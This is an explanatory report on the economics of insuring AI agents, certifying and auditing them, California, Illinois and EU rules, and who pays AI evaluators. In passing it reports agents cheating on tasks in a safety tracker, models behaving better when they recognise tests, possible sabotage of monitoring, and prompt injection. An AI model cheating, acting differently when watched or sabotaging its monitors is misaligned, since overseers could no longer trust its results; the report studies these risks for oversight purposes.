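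Munich Re, a German company that insures businesses and other insurers, covers companies that make AI models and companies that use them. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, told Newsmax that no technical measure can fully remove the risk of a model making errors. A deployer that has bought every worthwhile control will still have some failures, and may prefer paying a steady insurance premium to bearing an occasional large loss.

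Newsmax also describes a property company that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take out a special policy instead. Insurers can at least use decades of claims to estimate how often human employees make costly mistakes.

Insurers are also asking about AI when they sell older kinds of policy. Those that insure company directors against lawsuits are paying more attention to model testing and controls on suppliers, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*.

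The market for separate policies is still small. Trout and colleagues put the largest limits at about $50 million and describe the policies as expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow. Demand may exceed supply. They cite a survey in which more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for cover designed for generative AI, though such answers may overstate what they would actually pay.

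### How strong the insurers' warnings are

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al., July 2026) makes the most detailed case for AI insurance. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and its other authors include insurers, academics, and one researcher each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Not every author endorses every claim.

The best-known figure in Trout and colleagues' report is that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. They took it from a fact sheet by Aon, an insurance broker, and don't explain how Aon arrived at it. Three of the report's authors work for Aon, so the two documents aren't fully independent. Silent exposure is also very hard to measure, because insurers often don't ask which customers use agents.

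The report also warns that a catastrophe causing about $100 billion in direct damage could then wipe several trillion dollars off US GDP over five years. Trout and colleagues assume the $100 billion figure and give no probability for such a disaster. They base the GDP figure on earlier cyberattack scenarios and on the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. After those attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and halted construction projects.

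The 2001 attacks support the idea that a loss of insurance can make a disaster worse, but not by as much as the report suggests. By the report's figures, the attacks destroyed about $56 billion in lives and property, in 2026 dollars, and cost the economy about $150 billion in total. That total was less than three times the direct damage, compared with at least 20 times in the AI scenario.

Trout and colleagues also estimate that US GDP could be about $200 billion higher in ten years if insurers support the adoption of AI well than if they support it badly. They started with the International Monetary Fund's forecast of gains from AI, then raised and lowered the US score for AI readiness. But they chose the size of those changes themselves, so the result mostly reflects their assumption about how much insurance matters.

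Companies that sell AI insurance profit when businesses worry about being uninsured. Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC both certifies and insures AI agents, and the report itself discloses a conflict of interest over AIUC-1, the company's certificate. This is a good reason not to rely on the 90% figure. The underlying problem is probably real, though, since insurers that sell no AI policies would have little reason to file exclusions if they were sure their existing policies didn't cover AI.

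### When every customer relies on the same model

Insurance works best when customers have their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It will pay $10 million in an average year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

In most years the insurer will pay between about $7 million and $13 million. Its payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so it can be safe with fairly modest reserves.

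Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a single fault makes all their agents fail together. The insurer's average payout is still $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Selling more policies to users of that model only makes that loss larger.

To keep its promises, the insurer would need about $1 billion available at all times. Premiums would supply some of it, and investors would have to put up a little over $900 million. If investors wanted an extra 8% a year for risking their money, the insurer would have to pay them about $73 million a year, or $73,000 per policy. Each customer would have to pay about $83,000 for cover against an average loss of $10,000, and most would probably refuse.

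Spreading customers across several models reduces the problem. If the customers were divided equally among three models that failed independently, the insurer would lose about $333 million roughly once every 34 years, and would almost never lose the full $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models businesses use. Many deployers keep a second developer's model as a backup. This helps if the main model stops working, but less if it keeps running and makes mistakes that nobody notices.

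According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model leading to thousands of claims at once.

Insurers can protect themselves by excluding losses caused by the underlying model. The refund shop might then be covered if it set the agent's refund limit wrongly, but not if a fault in the model made the agent invent a refund policy. Proving which happened requires good logs, so insurers that use this exclusion have a reason to demand them. But the exclusion also leaves the shop to bear losses from model faults, which it can do least to prevent, and the developer's standard contract may limit compensation to a year's fees.

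### Limits, reinsurance and government backstops

The simplest way for an insurer to protect itself is to limit how much each policy pays. If the insurer in the example paid no more than $250,000 per customer, the shared failure would cost it $250 million instead of $1 billion. The customers would bear the other $750 million, and any part they couldn't pay would fall on the people they harmed.

Insurers can also buy *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might agree to pay everything above the first $100 million of an insurer's losses from a shared failure. It can take on this risk more cheaply because it also covers hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year. But if it made the same agreement with ten insurers whose customers all used one model, and a failure of that model cost each insurer $1 billion, it would owe $9 billion at once. Reinsurers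 therefore have a strong reason to ask which models an insurer's customers use, and could require insurers to insist on certain controls.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI disasters that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They suggest agreeing on the terms of government support beforehand, since governments usually end up paying part of the cost of very large disasters. The United States has such an arrangement for nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover the first $500 million or so, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

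A government backstop can weaken the incentive to buy controls. Suppose the government agreed to pay everything above $200 million in the shared failure, at no charge. The insurer's expected cost would fall from $10 million a year to $2 million, and taxpayers would take on the other $8 million. A control that halved the chance of the failure would now save the insurer only $1 million a year instead of $5 million, so the insurer would offer a much smaller discount for it. A government could avoid this by charging for the backstop, and charging less when the controls are good, or by making safety requirements a condition of it.

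The largest developers have the least to gain from the policies now on sale. A company with Anthropic's cash reserves hardly needs a $50 million policy. It would need cover for losses of tens of billions of dollars, which private insurers are least willing to sell. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 securities filing that it may not be adequately insured, but companies routinely include such warnings, so this one shows little about what cover it has.

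Trout and colleagues propose that the leading developers insure one another through a company they jointly own, as American nuclear operators do for some of their losses. A developer that had to help pay for its rivals' disasters would have good reason to insist on inspecting their controls.

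## How demand for independent certificates and audits forms

A business choosing an AI agent has to judge how well the agent is controlled, usually with less expertise than an insurer and no chance to inspect it closely. Every seller will say its agent is safe. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good products out of a market, even when people would pay for them.

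### When buyers can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones

Suppose half the agents on sale are safe and half are unsafe. Buyers know this but can't tell which is which. (The figures are invented.)

| | Safe agent | Unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to supply | $70,000 | $15,000 |

A buyer who picks at random gets an agent worth $60,000 on average, and won't pay more than that. Safe sellers would lose $10,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe agents remain, and the price falls to $20,000. Each safe agent would have been worth $30,000 more than it cost to supply, and that gain is lost. If at least 62.5% of the agents had been safe, the average value would have been at least $70,000 and the safe sellers could have stayed.

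An accurate certificate keeps safe sellers in the market if it costs less than $30,000. If it costs $10,000, a safe seller spends $80,000 in total, sells for $100,000 and keeps $20,000. If sellers competed more, buyers would get some of that gain through lower prices.

Real tests let some unsafe agents through, so the seller of an unsafe agent can pay the $10,000 and hope to sell at the certified price. The table assumes that every safe agent passes and that buyers know how often unsafe ones pass.

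| Unsafe agents that would pass | Do unsafe sellers apply? | Price of a certified agent | Safe seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | No | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | Yes | $86,700 | $6,700 |
| 36% | Yes | $78,800 | −$1,200 |

If an unsafe seller has a 10% chance of passing, it would pay $10,000 for an expected gain of $8,000, so it doesn't apply for the certificate, which therefore works as well as a perfect one. At 20%, applying is worthwhile for unsafe sellers, and one in six certified agents is unsafe. Safe sellers still make a small profit.

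The 36% figure assumes that sellers who fail can try a second auditor with the same error rate. Safe sellers then lose money and leave, and the certificate becomes worthless, even though each auditor is no worse than before. A certificate may therefore need a rule that sellers disclose failed attempts, or some other limit on trying several auditors.

The values in the example are what the agents are worth to buyers, so certificates that depend on demand from buyers will tend to neglect harm to outsiders such as the uncle.

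### What purchasing departments ask for

Certificates also save money by replacing repeated checks. If a company sells its agent to 50 businesses and each spends $2,000 examining it, together they spend $100,000 to learn much the same thing. A $10,000 certificate that they all trusted would save most of that.

Business customers already ask software suppliers for evidence about security, and some are starting to ask about AI agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares the main options for providing this evidence. The options cover different things, so a supplier could hold one and fail another.

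| | What it examines | A question it might answer about the refund agent | Who oversees the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | Has the company assessed the agent's risks and made someone responsible for them? | Accreditation bodies |
| SOC 2 | The supplier's general controls over its service | Who can get into the database of customers' addresses? | The American accountants' institute, AICPA |
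| AIUC-1 | The agent and the controls around it | Can a customer trick the agent into paying a refund it shouldn't? | The company that created it |

ISO 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers matters such as policies, risk assessments and how an organisation corrects its mistakes. A company can do all of this well and still deploy an agent that fails.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. One type of report describes the controls on a single date, while another covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, and gives a buyer considerably more information.

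AIUC-1 deals most directly with agents. AIUC, a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, including some against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. After the yearly audit, AIUC repeats its technical tests every three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

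A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. A supplier with one well-controlled agent and one poorly controlled one could certify only the first and put the certificate on its home page. According to Zeltser, some of the safety and society controls also require only documents. Those categories include some of the harm to outsiders that buyers have least reason to investigate.

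Governments are large buyers too. In March 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave state agencies 120 days to develop certification criteria for AI suppliers. Mondaq's *Executive Order N-5-26* explains that suppliers seeking state contracts would have to "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" on illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. The requirement would affect companies across the country, since many want to sell to California.

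A test separates safe products from unsafe ones better than a supplier's own statement does, because a careless supplier can still write a good policy. A statement may help a little if suppliers fear losing the contract or being sued over a false one. The state would need outside checks to find out which statements were true.

### A comparison that buyers get free

Buyers can get some information about the models behind agents for free. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's own safety tests. One set of 25 scenarios measures how often agents cheat on their tasks.

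| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to a company choosing a model. Google's two models also differ widely, so the developer's name is a poor guide. But the tracker compares models, and the refund shop's risk depends just as much on the tools and limits the shop adds. If two suppliers build agents on the same model, the tracker can't help a customer choose between them.

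Published comparisons are hard to sell because nobody needs to pay for one after it has been published. Suppose a good comparison would cost $500,000 to produce and each of 10,000 deployers would gain $200 a year from it. Together they would gain $2 million a year, but no single deployer would pay for it. Economists call this kind of product a public good, and markets usually supply too little of it.

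Gray Swan has a commercial reason to pay for the tests, since it sells AI security products and the tracker advertises its expertise. That may be reason enough to fund tests that attract attention, but perhaps not to repeat them for years after every model update. Companies that sell testing could also gain from making the risks look serious. Gray Swan is also connected to OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, because its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The ranking may be fair, but buyers would have more reason to trust it if an unconnected group repeated the tests.

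Governments and donors could pay for comparisons that no company finds worth publishing. Developers could also pay, though those with poor results would have little reason to. A developer that expects its model to score well already has a reason to publicise the tests, much as a safe seller in the example has a reason to buy a certificate.

### An insurer that writes the test

Insurers want evidence for their own use and may give a discount to customers who supply it. AIUC has built a business around the link between evidence and discounts, and does most of the jobs involved itself.

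| Job | Who does it for AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | AIUC |
| Chooses an auditor from those approved | The supplier seeking the certificate |
| Collects evidence and writes the report | The auditor (Schellman was the first) |
| Runs the technical tests | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Sells insurance that the certificate makes possible | AIUC |

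According to Zeltser, the critic Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC gains when more suppliers get certified, so it may be tempted to make the requirements easy. Suppliers can also choose an auditor that promises a quick result, as has happened with SOC 2. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

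AIUC's founders reply that the company would suffer directly if agents it had certified caused losses, because it also insures those agents. Ordinary auditors, by contrast, rarely pay when a client's product fails. How much this restrains AIUC depends on how much of the loss it would bear.

Suppose, using invented figures, that certifying a weak agent would bring AIUC $50,000 in fees but add $200,000 to expected insurance claims. If AIUC bore all the claims, it would lose $150,000 by being lenient. If reinsurers had agreed to bear 90% of them, AIUC's share would be $20,000 and leniency would earn it $30,000. The reinsurers would then need to watch the certification closely. If the supplier bought a certificate but no insurance, AIUC would have no claims to pay, though its reputation might suffer.

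The founders' argument also applies only to losses the policy would cover, so a buyer could reasonably treat AIUC-1 as better evidence about insured losses than about harm to strangers. AIUC could help by publishing how much of the insurance risk it keeps and how claims compare between certified and uncertified agents.

### Audits as evidence in court

A company may buy an audit to show a court that it took reasonable care. California has written this use of audits into law. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise expert AI auditors, and AB 1405, which requires auditors to register.

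In the enacted text of California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), an *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a recognised auditor that has shown the state's Government Operations Agency that it is expert at assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California.

If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court can consider the audit but doesn't have to rule for the company that bought it. The law doesn't specify how much weight the audit should carry. A judge will presumably also want to know what the auditor found.

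An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created much stronger demand for certification. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant could prove otherwise.

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $5 million claim and would lose 60% of such cases. Its expected damages are $60,000 a year.

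| Situation | Chance of losing the case | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 60% | $60,000 |
| Audit that the court merely considers | 50% | $50,000 |
| Certificate that creates a presumption of care | 30% | $30,000 |
| Audit finds a weakness that the developer ignores | 80% | $80,000 |

With these invented figures, an audit is worth $10,000 to the developer under the enacted rule and would have been worth $30,000 under the abandoned one. Developers would have bought more audits under the abandoned rule, but injured people would have found it harder to win their cases, including those harmed by a system that a lenient auditor had wrongly certified.

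Reporting requirements could discourage some companies from buying audits. AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to fix it, and the auditor must keep the report for at least ten years. A company that suspects serious problems and doesn't intend to fix them would be better off in court without such a report, so the companies that most need an audit may be the least willing to buy one.

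Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says companies would opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. Fathom sponsored SB 813, so it has an interest in making the system sound attractive. The enacted law offers fairly little legal clarity, and the value of the signal will depend on whom the state recognises.

### Who may audit, and from when

Buyers can have as much trouble judging auditors as judging agents. If they can't tell a rigorous auditor from a careless one, the careless one can charge less and take the business. California's two laws are meant to solve this second version of Akerlof's problem.

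AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor has to register and publish its qualifications, services and methods. It can't audit a system it helped design, or assign anyone to the audit who had a major role in that system at the client during the previous 12 months. The law also bars auditors with financial or other interests that could be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these requirements by following their profession's existing rules.

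The registry will display a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors on it. Registration should deter obvious misconduct, since the public can report auditors and the state can remove them. A buyer learns much less from it about whether an auditor would notice a flaw in a monitor. Recognition as an IVO is meant to provide that information.

Newsom then brought some of the deadlines forward in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Published summaries disagree about the new dates, and a law firm's article on Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027 for the registry. The order's section numbers show that December 1 is correct.

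| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for recognising IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors from doing covered audits | January 1, 2029 | Unchanged |

Auditors will be able to register about 13 months before they have to. A rigorous firm might register early to distinguish itself. The ban may never cover many private checks of agents, because it applies only to audits of controls needed to comply with state law.

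SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where practicable, including by accepting other audits that meet its requirements. Mondaq suggests that companies might reuse work done for ISO 42001 or SOC 2 after checking for gaps. Neither focuses on how an agent behaves, so the gaps could be large.

### Who pays the state's costs

Under AB 1405, auditors pay a yearly fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the registration system. The money goes into a special fund, and the legislature has to approve any spending from it. Auditors will probably pass the fee on to the companies they audit, which may pass it on to their own customers.

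The agency expected a 2025 version of the bill to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The legislature has changed the bill since then, so the cost may be different. If the registry cost $5 million a year and fees covered all of it, each auditor would pay $50,000 a year if 100 registered, or $10,000 if 500 did. A large accounting firm could easily afford $50,000, but a specialist firm with six employees might decide not to register.

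Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have let the state charge IVOs for the cost of supervising them, but the enacted version has no fee clause. Taxpayers will therefore have to pay for recognising IVOs unless the legislature finds another source of funding. They will also have to cover any registry set-up costs that arise before auditors start paying fees.

Using public money has some justification. A good registry helps buyers, injured people and courts as well as the auditors on it, and a high fee could leave the market with too few auditors. But companies that use audits to reduce their legal costs would get part of the benefit at taxpayers' expense.

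### Why trade associations objected

The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter sent on August 25. By then, the legislature had dropped plans for a new state commission and made clear that audits were voluntary.

The alliance called the law premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI need an outside audit, or what the audit should examine. Methods for auditing AI are still developing, and state recognition might favour a poor method merely because it came early. That worry is reasonable, but waiting also has a drawback, because auditors have little reason to train staff before they expect customers.

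The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a joint letter against AB 1405 in which four groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without adequate standards, professional rules or resources. The committee took this as a reason to build a framework. The market could remain small for a long time if audits aren't required because there are too few auditors, and auditors aren't organised because audits aren't required.

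The alliance's complaint about qualifications seems stronger. SB 813 lets the agency decide whether an IVO needs a minimum amount of experience, outside accreditation or independently validated methods. In the hidden-quality example, the certificate stopped working once about a third of unsafe agents could pass, so recognising weak auditors could make certificates ineffective. The agency could still set strict criteria before the May 2027 deadline.

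TechNet feared that states would adopt incompatible rules, and pointed to proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. A safe seller in the example can afford to spend up to $30,000 on certification. If certificates cost $10,000 each, it could buy two, but it would leave the market if four states each required their own, for a total of $40,000. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, but it doesn't guarantee that one audit will be enough.

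The alliance also expected voluntary audits to become compulsory in practice. If courts consider audits, a company without one may look careless. The alliance wanted the law to include a rule that the absence of an audit can't by itself prove negligence, but the enacted text provides only that failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability.

Customers could create the same pressure without any law. Once most safe sellers have certificates, buyers will suspect any seller without one. In the example, a safe seller without a certificate would be offered $20,000 for a product worth $100,000. This pressure is useful when the certificate is accurate and costs less than the gain from it, but it is wasteful for a small company whose agent only does low-risk tasks such as suggesting recipes.

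The alliance would rather require companies with high-risk AI to manage risks and assess the likely impact themselves. This would cost less than an outside audit and might uncover many problems. But the company would be judging its own product, so a buyer would have to take its word for the result.

### When the law requires a check

Regulators can create demand when buyers and courts don't create enough. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. The heads of leading AI companies also committed to outside evaluation after this year's attacks by AI agents. A legal duty would still bind them if keeping that commitment became expensive.

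Illinois has gone further than California. Its legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would require developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor would get access to all the material it reasonably needed, and the developer would publish a summary of the findings.

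OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, although OpenAI belongs to the alliance that opposed California's voluntary system. These positions are compatible because a company can prefer a narrow duty to a broad scheme with uncertain legal effects. A developer that already spends heavily on safety may also gain when its competitors have to prove that they do the same. An audit costing $2 million would be 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the market leaders.

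A federal system could remove some of the differences between states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have made large developers hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), dated July 22, also provides for federally licensed IVOs. If it became law, an organisation recognised in California might therefore need a separate federal licence.

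Experts advising Newsom want California to make audits compulsory too. Their November recommendations include requiring independent auditors to test AI models and letting the state license auditors and revoke their licences (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). These are proposals for the legislature and do not change the September laws.

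The experts also recommend a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This is an odd choice, because the government wants companies to buy more audits. If a 10% surcharge raised the price of a voluntary audit from $30,000 to $33,000, some companies would stop buying it. The surcharge would do less harm if audits were compulsory, because developers couldn't avoid it by skipping the audit. But the money wouldn't necessarily improve auditing, because it would go towards providing access to computing.

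### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. This is a check that the system meets the law's requirements, including those on testing, records and human oversight. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk.

The EU AI Act creates limited demand for independent auditors. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment, the supplier can assess for itself whether its system complies. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, particularly if the supplier hasn't fully applied recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often already require an outside assessor.

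The European Commission estimated the costs in its 2021 impact assessment for the law. It assumed that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000.

| Cost | Commission's estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000 to €7,000 per system |
| Verifying that the system meets them | €3,000 to €7,500 per system |
| Human oversight by the deployer | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |

Verification would therefore add roughly 2% to 4% to the price, and oversight could cost the deployer more than that over a few years. These estimates predate today's agents, which act more often and can do more damage, so they are a weak guide to what a deployer will pay for reviewers now.

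A supplier would face a much larger bill if it had no quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to keep its products in line with the rules. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the upper figure, setting one up would cost €3,300 per sale for a supplier that sold 100 AI systems, but €165,000 per sale for one that sold two. The smaller supplier might give up on its product, even if it was safe.

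The EU has also postponed the duties. They were due to apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment in August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus amendment moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Suppliers now have more time to spread the cost. Assessors that hired staff for the original dates have to pay them for another year or more, or let them go.

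### How large the market is

Britain had an assurance industry of about £1 billion in 2024, while the Californian trade groups claim that AI auditing barely exists. Much of the difference comes from what each source counts. The British figure includes developers, general consultancies, and firms that sell testing tools and advice. The government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) identified only 84 of the industry's 524 companies as specialists in AI assurance.

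The same publication forecast that the industry could grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035, or about 18% a year for 11 years. The government wants this industry to grow, and its forecast depends on companies wanting to buy assurance. Voluntary rules and postponed duties make that demand less certain.

The total is also a poor guide to the supply of auditors for the most capable models. The Illinois threshold would cover only a few developers, but auditing any of them would take scarce technical skills and extensive access. A firm that checks recruitment software for bias can't simply switch to investigating whether a new model would sabotage its own monitoring. The market could therefore have hundreds of suppliers but only a handful who can audit the most capable models, and almost as few customers for that work.

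## Who pays the evaluators, and how payment affects their findings

An evaluator of the most capable models may have only four or five possible customers. If each supplies a fifth or a quarter of its income, it can hardly afford to lose one by publishing a harsh report. Someone else could fund the evaluator, but whoever pays usually has some say over who does the work, whether they are hired again, and who reads the report.

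### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who can end the work | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the public if the contract allows it |
| Donors | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors, by stopping grants, or the developer, by ending access | Usually the public, without confidential details |
| The state | A public agency | The agency or the legislature | The agency, which may keep it secret |
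| A common pool filled by a levy | The pool's managers | The pool's managers | Depends on the pool's rules |
| Users or insurers | The user or insurer | The user or insurer | The user or insurer |

Unless a law requires developers to let evaluators in, a developer can end the work in every row by refusing access.

Users and insurers have good reason to want accurate findings, because they lose money when a model fails. But a single online shop can't demand to inspect OpenAI. A group of insurers could do so more easily, especially if they refused to cover a model that nobody had examined.

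An invented example shows how payment by the developer can affect a report. An evaluator makes $400,000 a year in profit from a developer's contract, which could run for four more years. A critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, an expected loss of $640,000. If the evaluator softens the report, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out and it loses $10 million in other business, an expected loss of $500,000. The evaluator is therefore $140,000 better off, on average, if it softens the report.

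Either of two changes would give the evaluator a financial reason to report honestly. Someone else could decide whether to renew the contract, so that a critical report would cost the evaluator nothing. Or random repeat checks could raise the chance of discovery to 10%, in which case softening the report would cost an expected $1 million.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that tried both changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors.

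The experiment covered 473 factories and ran for two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of the factories for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had three main parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.

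In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

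The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the factories that had polluted most. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a factory from the middle of a group of 100 to about 42nd cleanest. This modest improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, without tightening any pollution limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. A government that copied only the central payment might get much less than an 80% improvement.

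### What carries over to AI

The payment system would be fairly easy to copy for AI evaluation. A pool could pay evaluators a fixed fee, and a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests. The finding about auditors who worked under both systems suggests that relying on evaluators' good character would work less well than giving them good incentives.

Repeat checks would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the two readings. AI evaluators have no agreed way of measuring whether a model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models recognise tests and behave better during them. Two honest teams could therefore get different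 results, and a bonus for matching the second team's result might penalise the first team even if its work was better.

Random assignment also requires many auditors who can do the same job. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and METR in what agents can do without supervision, so a lottery between them would often assign the wrong one. NPR reports an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. If only two of them could examine a developer's internal monitoring, the developer could stay on good terms with both.

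The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations is probably legal. The factories had to admit an auditor, and the regulator could penalise or close those that polluted too much. Most AI developers can still refuse an evaluator or ignore a bad report. The factories might not have cut their pollution if the truthful reports had gone to an office with no power over them.

### Credit ratings and the levy on listed companies

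Credit ratings offer a way to isolate the effect of payment on evaluators' findings. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings through subscriptions, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to about the same level.

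Payment seems to have affected both agencies' judgement, even though they had valuable reputations to protect. Going back to subscriptions wouldn't be simple, because investors can share a rating with others who haven't paid for it, and buyers can do the same with a published comparison of AI models.

Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to expose Enron's fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this failure as a warning about AI evaluators. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditing firms. Listed companies must fund the board through a fee based mainly on their market value, and they can't withhold it if the board criticises their auditor. The board's budget was about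 $400 million in 2025.

The levy pays for checks on the auditors, but companies still choose and pay the auditors. The AI equivalent would be a levy for repeating evaluators' tests while developers continued to pay for the first round. Compulsory funding also doesn't protect the board from politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget, and it removed the chairman in 2021.

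### Anthropic pays Accenture directly

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources".

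A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the company's criteria for evaluators. This includes holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so Anthropic's fees probably make little difference to Accenture as a whole. They may matter much more to Faculty, or to the manager in charge of the contract.

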